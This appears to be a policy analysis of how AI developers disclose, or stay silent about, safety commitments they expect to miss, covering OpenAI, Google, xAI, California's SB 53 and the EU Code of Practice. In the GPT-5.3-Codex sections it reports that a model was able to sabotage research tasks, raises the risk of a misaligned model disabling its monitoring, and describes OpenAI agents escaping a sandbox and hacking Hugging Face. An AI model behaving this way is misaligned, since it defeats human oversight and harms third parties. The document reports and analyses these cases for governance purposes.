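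OpenAI's leaders must have known about the shortfall long before May 2024. Between the announcement and Kahn's report, they had at least three quarterly opportunities to compare the team's budget with the pledge. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. The executives knew they were refusing requests from a team that was far below its expected share of compute. That doesn't show they expected to miss the total in 2027, although a late surge is less plausible after the breakup of the team that was supposed to use much of the compute.

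The number of days between the due date and OpenAI's first statement cannot be computed for this pledge, because the four years do not end until July 2027. A duty to disclose expected breaches would have had little effect on the pledge, since OpenAI could always have answered that the spending would come later. For the duty to work, the pledge would have needed a schedule. If OpenAI had published yearly amounts in 2023, it would have seen in its own budget meetings when it was falling behind, and the team could have cited the published figures.

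### Google's late model card

Google publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model's testing, limits and safety performance. It had promised such reports more than once. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) states that Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities, for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. According to Transformer, Google also pledged in Seoul to tell the public what its models can and cannot do and which uses are suitable or unsuitable. Transformer argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was plainly covered, since Google's own launch post called it state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks.

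As reported, the promises set no deadline for publishing a report after a release. The natural reading is that the report should be published when the model is released, because people need to know a model's limits when they start using it. The table therefore counts from the release date.

| Date (2025) | What Google did or said | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model | 0 |
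| 2 April | Tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 3 April | Tells TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is experimental | 9 |
| 16 April | Publishes a short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Adds details of specific evaluations and mentions unnamed outside testers | 34 |
| 29 August | Has by now told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute received the model, but only after release | 157 |

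Google's first known statement came eight days after the implied due date, in response to a journalist's question. Users who did not read Fortune or TechCrunch had to wait for the card.

Google explained that it releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and publishes the card at the production launch. TIME pointed out that Google had by then opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. A release that wide is hard to call limited, but because Google did not count an experimental release as a release, it could postpone the report without changing its promises.

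Google must have known by 25 March at the latest that the report would be late, because it had already run the tests and it alone chose the release date. The explanation describes a standing practice, so staff had probably decided earlier that this type of launch would go without a card. Unlike a security team that cannot be sure when its hardware will arrive, Google had almost nothing to forecast. It could have said on launch day what was missing and when it would publish it.

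Google did say something close to this three weeks later. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) opens with a schedule: a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities would appear regularly, "including one coming soon". The first of those details arrived twelve days afterwards. If Google had published the same paragraph on 25 March, critics could still have objected to the delay, but they would have known the plan. Instead they had to work out whether Google had forgotten its promise, abandoned it or interpreted it differently.

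Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 29 August the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders who test each model and say when they tested it. The first request would have closed the loophole that Google relied on. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks by the UK institute "as part of our development process", although it had given the institute this model only after the public could use it.

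PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes two claims, and the second is stronger. The first is that Google broke the spirit of the commitment to assess risks before deployment, by publishing its first report weeks after launch and leaving out external testing. But that commitment is about assessing risks, which Google says it did in time, and it asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The second claim is that Google explicitly violated the commitment to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in its risk assessments. Google did avoid direct questions on this in April, and the April update referred only to third-party testers. A company could argue that a general description of its outside testing is enough and that it need not list the testers of each model, but this argument is weak for Google because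 it had just declined to say whether any government was involved.

According to TIME, OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. For GPT-4.1, Nolan writes, OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". People could disagree with that classification, but they knew not to wait for a report.

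### xAI's missed deadline

TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the Seoul signatories, so xAI's framework was due before the next summit, which the UK government said France would host. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, and xAI published a framework the same day but marked it as a draft. The draft applied only to unspecified future models not yet in development, and it did not explain how the company would choose and apply safeguards, which is the main purpose of a framework. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

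xAI did not publish a revised version by then. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, pointed this out, and TechCrunch reported on 13 May that xAI had not acknowledged the missed deadline on its official channels. xAI published its finished Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. If that counts as its first public response, it came 102 days after the deadline, longer than the three months xAI had originally given itself.

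No inside account of what happened at xAI between February and August is available, so we can't tell who expected the delay or when. But a company can see how close its own policy document is to completion. If nobody had a near-final text in late April, the people responsible knew they would probably miss the promised date. They could have posted one sentence giving a new date. That notice would have revealed no trade secrets and would hardly have caused a false alarm, which are the usual objections to early warning.

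The Midas Project could find this failure by checking the date, whereas Kahn needed six people willing to talk about OpenAI's internal budgets, and even then OpenAI could dispute what the pledge meant. A precise date therefore achieves much of what a disclosure rule would, because outsiders can tell when a company misses it without saying so. This also gives companies a reason to avoid precise dates, and a duty that applied only to dated promises would strengthen that reason.

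### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI, Google and xAI each said nothing about their missed promises until somebody asked or noticed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025 describes one situation in which the company might lower its own standards, namely when another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires for the same kind of capability, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

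The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the harm that one more unguarded model adds when one already exists. Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse such a model, and the rival's product already gives 950 of them all the help they could use. If OpenAI removed its safeguards completely, at most 50 more people would be able to do harm. The argument is sound in a case like this, but OpenAI makes the estimate itself, and the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival has almost no protection. Several developers with similar clauses could also lower their safeguards in response to one another, each staying slightly more protective than the last.

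The clause is a better notice provision than most because it requires a public statement about a specific kind of loosening. A company can meet a general promise to publish updates by editing the document and adding a line to a changelog. Anthropic's version 2.0 had a comparable exception. But OpenAI's clause does not require advance notice, so the company could acknowledge the adjustment on the day it took effect. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's conduct and assess the risk, so it would expect to lower its safeguards days or weeks before doing so, and it could tell a regulator or the public during that time without being required to.

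The April 2025 text was still OpenAI's framework at the end of that year. Meeting such requirements can delay development. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused aspects of development for two weeks because its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold, at which a policy document committed it to pause. It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. A company facing such a delay while a less careful competitor catches up has an obvious motive to use an adjustment clause if it has one.

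Google DeepMind reserved similar freedom, in looser terms, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer applies them, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on what others do. It did not commit to announcing when it relied on this condition. Separately, it said it would aim to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A government informed this way would learn about a dangerous model, but not necessarily about a safeguard the company had decided to skip.

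### How often companies keep voluntary promises

These three failures do not show how common failure is, because journalists rarely write about reports that arrive on time. For a more systematic assessment, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

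A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would score the same as one with no security. The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of conduct. OpenAI's first place is compatible with everything Kahn reported, because the compute pledge was not among the White House commitments. Companies also get the same score whether they disclose something before or after a journalist asks, so a high score does not indicate that a company would warn anyone of a promise it expected to miss.

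## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI, Google and xAI missed those promises without legal consequences. On 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect and required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. Less than six weeks later, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it.

### What a large developer must do

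SB 53 applies its main duties only to a "large frontier developer". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The main provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased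 model weights and the use of models inside the company. The company chooses its own commitments on each subject, and the law requires it to keep them.

Several other duties concern disclosure:

- Changes: the company reviews its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
- New models: no later than the day it deploys a model, the company publishes a transparency report. This summarises its risk assessments, the part outside evaluators played and the other steps it took under the framework.
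- Internal use: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.
- Statements: the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. Materiality is not defined. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

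Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that violates these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The section does not specify how to count violations, so a missing safeguard might count once or once for every model released without it. Even the penalties for several violations would be small relative to OpenAI's value, which modelrepublic puts at $730 billion.

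The good-faith exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework, and so fails to follow it, has still failed to comply, although a court might consider the mistake less severe.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what legislators removed or softened to meet opposition. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. They also made risk assessments for internally used models confidential, whereas the earlier draft required companies to publish them. This change matters for the OpenAI dispute, which is about a safeguard for internal use.

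### Why the law requires no warning

Each of these disclosure duties arises after the company has changed its framework, deployed a model, completed an assessment or made a statement. SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery, but again after the event. A security team's forecast that the company will probably miss a commitment in three months triggers none of these duties.

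SB 53's requirement to submit internal-use summaries comes closest to a duty to disclose anticipated deviations. If a company assessed the danger of running a powerful model without a promised safeguard, it would have to send the state a summary, and an official might learn of the gap in time to ask about it. But the requirement covers risk assessments, and a forecast that a safeguard will be late may not count as one. On a three-month schedule, the summary could also arrive after the deviation.

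A company could create a duty of advance notice for itself that the state could enforce. SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company will update it and what will prompt an update. If a company promised there to announce any expected deviation 30 days ahead, failing to do so would violate the law. But the law gives companies no reason to add such a promise. OpenAI now designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. That document commits the company to publishing material updates within 30 days of making them, which is the longest delay the law allows.

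### A change that takes effect on day 0

In the earlier example, a clause requires an outside security test before release. The company realises that the testers will be late and changes the clause to allow itself ninety days after release. The new clause takes effect on day 0, the day the model launches.

| Day | Event | What SB 53 requires the company to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| −90 | The security team puts the chance of missing the test at 70% | Nothing |
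| −20 | Executives approve the new clause | Nothing yet |
| 0 | The clause takes effect and the model launches without the test | A transparency report on the model |
| 30 | The period for publishing the change ends | The new framework and a justification |
| 90 | The test is due under the new clause | Nothing further |

If the company waits until the deadline, it publishes the new clause 120 days after the forecast and 50 days after the executives' decision. By then, customers have used the model for a month. One could argue that the company "makes" the modification when the executives approve it, but the deadline would still fall 10 days after the launch.

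It is also unclear whether the company breaks the law between day 0 and day 30, when the public can see only the old clause, which the company is not following. The attorney general could argue that the statute requires compliance with a published framework, so an unpublished amendment can't excuse the departure. The company would answer that the 30-day period makes sense only if a change can take effect before it is public. If the company is right, it can depart from its public text for a month without breaking the law.

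The transparency report limits this freedom somewhat. On launch day, the company has to summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If it reported that it had met all the requirements and left out the amendment, readers would compare the report with the old framework, the only version available to them, and conclude that the outside test was finished. The report would then probably be a misleading statement about compliance. To avoid this, the company would have to mention the change at launch, 30 days before the deadline for publishing the amendment. But a company that only uses the model internally publishes no transparency report, so it could leave the change undisclosed for the full 30 days.

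### When silence can mislead

SB 53 bans misleading statements but does not require companies to correct earlier ones. The exception protects a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which seems to mean the circumstances when the company made it. If the company sincerely promised the outside test in January and its forecast worsened in April, the January promise would not become unlawful, and the company could stay silent until launch.

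The risk begins when the company makes another statement. Suppose that on day −60 the head of policy tells a legislative committee that the company follows its framework and will finish the test before launch. If she has read the 70% forecast and doesn't mention it, her statement is misleading, because her listeners would assume the company expected to keep its promise. It would also be hard to call the statement reasonable. If nobody had told her about the forecast, she would have spoken in good faith, but a court would still have to decide whether it is reasonable for a company to reassure legislators without checking with its own security team.

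The framework on the company's website is a harder case. From day −20 the executives know that they will not follow the clause, yet it remains online. If the page counts as a statement that the company makes every day, it becomes misleading on the day they approve the change. The 30-day rule weighs against this reading, because the legislature accepted that an outdated text might stay up for a while. A promise about future conduct also may not be a statement about "compliance". But the ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk is broader, and it could cover a promise that the company no longer intends to keep.

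SB 53 therefore gives a company that expects to miss its commitment a reason to stop talking about it. Silence avoids false reassurance but leaves the public unaware of the problem. The law does make direct questions more useful. If a legislator asks whether the company still expects to finish the test before launch, the company can tell the truth, risk a penalty by answering falsely, or decline to answer, which would also be informative.

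### The clause OpenAI called ambiguous

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) stated that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold and could not rule it out. The model had exceeded the company's warning levels on all three of its cybersecurity evaluations. It succeeded in 80% of simulated network attack scenarios, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

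OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls and protection against misuse for models rated High in cybersecurity. For large-scale internal deployment, it also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment." Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that is good at hacking might disable the monitoring meant to catch it, and a company that uses the model widely in its own research gives it many chances to try.

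In the system card, OpenAI reported that it monitored its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, but only asynchronously, so the monitoring did not stop actions before they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which its framework requires it to show that safeguards are sufficient. In a note, OpenAI explained why it thought it did not need to meet that standard. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning that it could carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI promised to clarify this in future versions.

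The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the exchange that followed. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The group also argued that even if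 the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it first.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the column that describes the risk, next to the safeguards, and it is reasonable to read a safeguard in light of the risk it is supposed to reduce. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the April 2025 text, had also said only that a High cyber rating "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

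Two other passages in the framework favour the critics. In the first, OpenAI already plans to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity clause also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little. The second lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would be safe. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to argue in a Safeguards Report, with evidence, that the model lacked autonomy, and could not skip the report by assuming so. The critics' reading is better, although OpenAI's is not absurd.

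The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. It also described the network results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test suite from Irregular, a security company. OpenAI's definition also requires the model to be able to carry out something like a complete cyberattack unaided, including deceiving people where necessary, and GPT-5.3-Codex may well have fallen short of that. But OpenAI assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it, even though it had assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out.

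Under SB 53, much depends on whether OpenAI breached the clause or merely reinterpreted it. If the clause required the safeguards and the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework at the time, the company failed to comply, even if it sincerely believed otherwise. If OpenAI's reading is correct, it did not deviate. The 30-day rule doesn't apply because OpenAI changed no text and so had no modification to publish. This gives companies a reason to reinterpret a clause rather than amend it.

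The rule on misleading statements is a weaker basis for a case. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and someone who read only that would have assumed that these included safeguards against misalignment. But the admission about monitoring and the note on the wording came later in the card, so OpenAI could fairly argue that the document as a whole was honest. The Midas Project's publication, modelrepublic, raised a different problem, that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases the model.

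### What notice before the release would have changed

OpenAI had time to notice the problem. It wrote in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". It began monitoring internal use about five months before the February release, and said its new protections against misuse had taken months of work. Someone preparing for the threshold would presumably have read the short list of safeguards attached to it. The phrase "recently realized" suggests either that nobody took the misalignment clause seriously until late, or that its meaning became a problem only when OpenAI was about to fall short of it, but outsiders cannot tell which.

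The clause covered internal deployment, and the card lists GPT-5.3-Codex among the models OpenAI was already using and monitoring internally. If there was a breach, it may have begun before the 5 February launch, while outsiders could not see it. The launch-day note was early enough to explain the public release but possibly too late for the internal use at issue. To give advance notice of that use, OpenAI would have had to publish the note before its staff began using the model on a large scale.

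Suppose OpenAI had written in December 2025 that it expected a High rating soon, that its monitoring would not meet the misalignment standard, and that it thought the standard applied only to autonomous models. Critics would have objected then too, but OpenAI could still have changed its plans. It could have limited internal use while it built monitoring that could stop a dangerous action, or written a Safeguards Report arguing that the model lacked autonomy and asked outside experts to check the argument.

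Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. It found that the model was much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research tasks when told to, and that this might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. OpenAI used such an argument to justify skipping the safeguards. Apollo's tests were short and ran in a sandbox, so they did not show that the model could sabotage real research undetected. Still, a reviewer who knew in December that OpenAI would rely on the model's lack of autonomy could have designed a test of that autonomy.

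OpenAI could also have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the clause before staff used the model widely. That would have removed most of the legal problem, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI only to publish the revision and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Revising the clause early would have been more honest than reinterpreting it at launch, because readers could have judged the new rule before OpenAI relied on it.

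Notice might not have delayed the release, because nobody outside OpenAI could have blocked it and the company believed that the model lacked the relevant ability. But OpenAI had given early notice before without apparent difficulty. In a later announcement about a more dangerous model, it recalled outlining in June 2025 how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. It gave a similar public warning about the cyber threshold in November, but did not mention that one of the safeguards might not be ready.

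The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Nolan reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days, which seemed to meet OpenAI's condition for the extra safeguards. Johnston asked where those safeguards were now. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about its risk ratings but promised a technical report. The escape shows that the condition OpenAI had used to put off the safeguards could be met within months. Because it involved different models, it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

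### Which document the law covers

If the same dispute arose today, SB 53 might not apply in the same way. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI identifies this document as its framework under SB 53 and describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that can go beyond legal requirements. The new framework defines a cyber tier in almost the same words as the old High threshold, but OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures for that tier rather than a specific safeguard against misalignment.

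Anthropic had made a similar division earlier. According to modelrepublic, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. This framework was less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Anthropic therefore did not change its SB 53 framework when it dropped the policy's pause commitment in February 2026.

A company that divides its promises this way can abandon the voluntary ones without breaking its duty to comply with its legal framework. It still may not make misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic or OpenAI decided to drop a voluntary commitment and then assured customers that it would keep the commitment, the attorney general could bring a case. But SB 53 would not require the company to say anything about its decision, and the ban would not apply if it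 stayed silent.

### The attorney general's later suit

No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is known. In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's first major case against OpenAI over safety came in November, over the attack on Hugging Face. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Office of the Attorney General, 2026) announced a suit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the state also accused the company of stonewalling its investigations.

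The caption of the California Office of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. Section 17200 covers unlawful business practices, so a violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under it. The caption does not show whether the state will argue this, but it does show that the state chose older and broader laws as its main grounds.

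KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is injured, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, and evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour are excluded. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the state could dispute whether the evaluation exclusion applies.

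One of the complaint's opening allegations resembles a case about misleading silence. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If a court finds that these assurances were misleading, companies will have to be more careful about repeating them when internal evidence suggests otherwise. That finding would not by itself require a company to volunteer the evidence.

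### Other state laws and federal proposals

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves much the same gap as SB 53. According to modelrepublic, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, as SB 53 does. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) also describes a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties would require a company to report that it expects to miss a commitment.

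Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Depending on the timing and scope of the audit, an auditor could discover an anticipated deviation by asking for internal forecasts. But the audit requirement alone does not oblige a company to disclose an anticipated deviation between audits.

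In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger security throughout development and monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing. These changes would help companies catch a model misbehaving, but would not require them to disclose that they expect to miss a safeguard.

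Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals, none of them law. As described there, none would require a company to give notice of an anticipated deviation from its safety framework. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give officials a chance to ask about missing safeguards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an expected deviation even if the company did not report it.

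## The European Code of Practice's rule on expected non-adherence

Under Measure 1.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company that has good reason to think it will fall short of its framework must review the framework and plan how to stay within it. It doesn't have to show that review to anyone unless the regulator asks. SB 53 doesn't require a company to act when it expects to miss a commitment.

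### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Code is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to such models), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Act is vague about how to meet these duties and that the Code supplies the detail. The Code's safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

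Independent experts drafted the Code, which appeared on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta said it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that it may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. A signatory that does not follow Measure 1.3 therefore does not automatically break the law, but it loses the simplest way to prove that it complied.

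The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but the powers over general-purpose models started on schedule. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who, when asked in September about OpenAI's escaped agents, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model.

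### What starts an assessment

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". This wording is from the English text, the only official version, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

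The words "will be" bring anticipated deviations within the rule. "Reasonable grounds" makes the test depend on the evidence a company holds, even if its executives haven't accepted that evidence. If the security team reports that essential hardware will arrive two months late, the chief executive's optimism doesn't excuse the company from an assessment. The same wording makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by reinterpreting its own clause to suit itself, because that reading would also have to be reasonable.

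"Materially" excludes trivial lapses. Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its tests in 2024 would hardly qualify, whereas launching a model without its main protection against theft would. The Code does not define the word or state how probable a failure must be to require an assessment. In the hypothetical case of the company with late security hardware, the chance of a deviation was 42% in April and 70% in May. Believing that adherence "will be" undermined suggests thinking that failure is more likely than not, which would make the assessment due in May. However, the signatories also agreed to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A 42% chance of leaving a dangerous model's weights poorly protected seems worth a review, so a cautious company would start in April.

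The Code gives three examples of sufficient grounds: an upcoming change in how the company develops models that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable, serious incidents or near misses, and a likely change in the risks, for instance because a safeguard is likely to become less effective. The examples don't include a mere delay to a promised safeguard. Such a delay still fits the general wording, but a company with a good substitute could argue that it is not material.

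It is less clear how the rule applies to planned revisions. A company that intends to amend a clause before the deadline could argue that it will never fail to adhere, because the clause will have changed by then. If that argument worked, the rule would not cover cases like Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, which the company had prepared for months. The better reading is that the grounds arise when the company expects not to meet the clause as it stands, and that a later amendment is one possible response. The trigger also covers the adequacy of the framework, which a company has reason to doubt if it thinks its own rules are unworkable.

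Measure 1.3 applies only to the framework a company adopts under the Code. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to fit both the Code and Californian law. If OpenAI expected to break a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, Measure 1.3 would probably not require an assessment. By signing the Code, Google accepted a wider trigger than the one in its own 2025 framework, which covers only past failures.

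### What the company has to write down

An assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company asks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it expects to develop, sell and use them over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it identifies any instances of non-adherence since the last assessment, the reasons for them, and any measures it still needs to implement "to ensure continued adherence". If the past non-adherence or the outstanding measures give rise to "risks of future non-adherence", the company must make a remediation plan.

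The threshold for requiring a plan is lower than the threshold for requiring an early assessment. A company has to bring an assessment forward only if it has reasonable grounds to believe in a material failure, but during any assessment, a risk of failure is enough to require a plan. For example, if a routine annual assessment finds a 15% chance that a safeguard will be late, the company must plan for it, even though that chance probably would not have required an early assessment.

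The duty to give reasons covers only past failures. An expected failure appears in the assessment indirectly, first as a measure the company still has to implement and then as the subject of a remediation plan. The Code does not require the company to record when it first foresaw the problem, who foresaw it or how likely it seemed. It also sets no deadline for finishing the assessment and does not prescribe what a remediation plan must contain, so a company might plan to speed up the work, delay the launch or replace the missing safeguard.

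It might also weaken the promise, but the Code limits this somewhat. The amended framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art", and the company must add a changelog explaining how and why it changed the text. Measure 4.2 separately bars a signatory from proceeding with a model unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are likely to become unacceptable soon, the company must act before proceeding. California's law has no such bar. Under the Code, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them in the framework.

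Someone also has to combine the different teams' forecasts and notice when an assessment is due. To satisfy Measure 8.1, a large company can, for example, have a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products monitor risk management, while a board committee or similar body oversees it. That executive would be the obvious choice to track the forecasts and assessments too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

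### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give it unredacted access to their frameworks and any updates "within five business days of either being confirmed". The glossary defines a confirmed text as one that has received the approvals the company's own governance procedures require.

The period runs from an amendment's approval, even if the amendment takes effect later. In the earlier Californian example, executives approved a weaker clause 20 days before launch. If their approval was the final one, the AI Office would receive the new clause about 13 days before launch. But because the Code sets no minimum interval between approving an amendment and relying on it, a company that approved the change on launch day could deliver it a week after launch.

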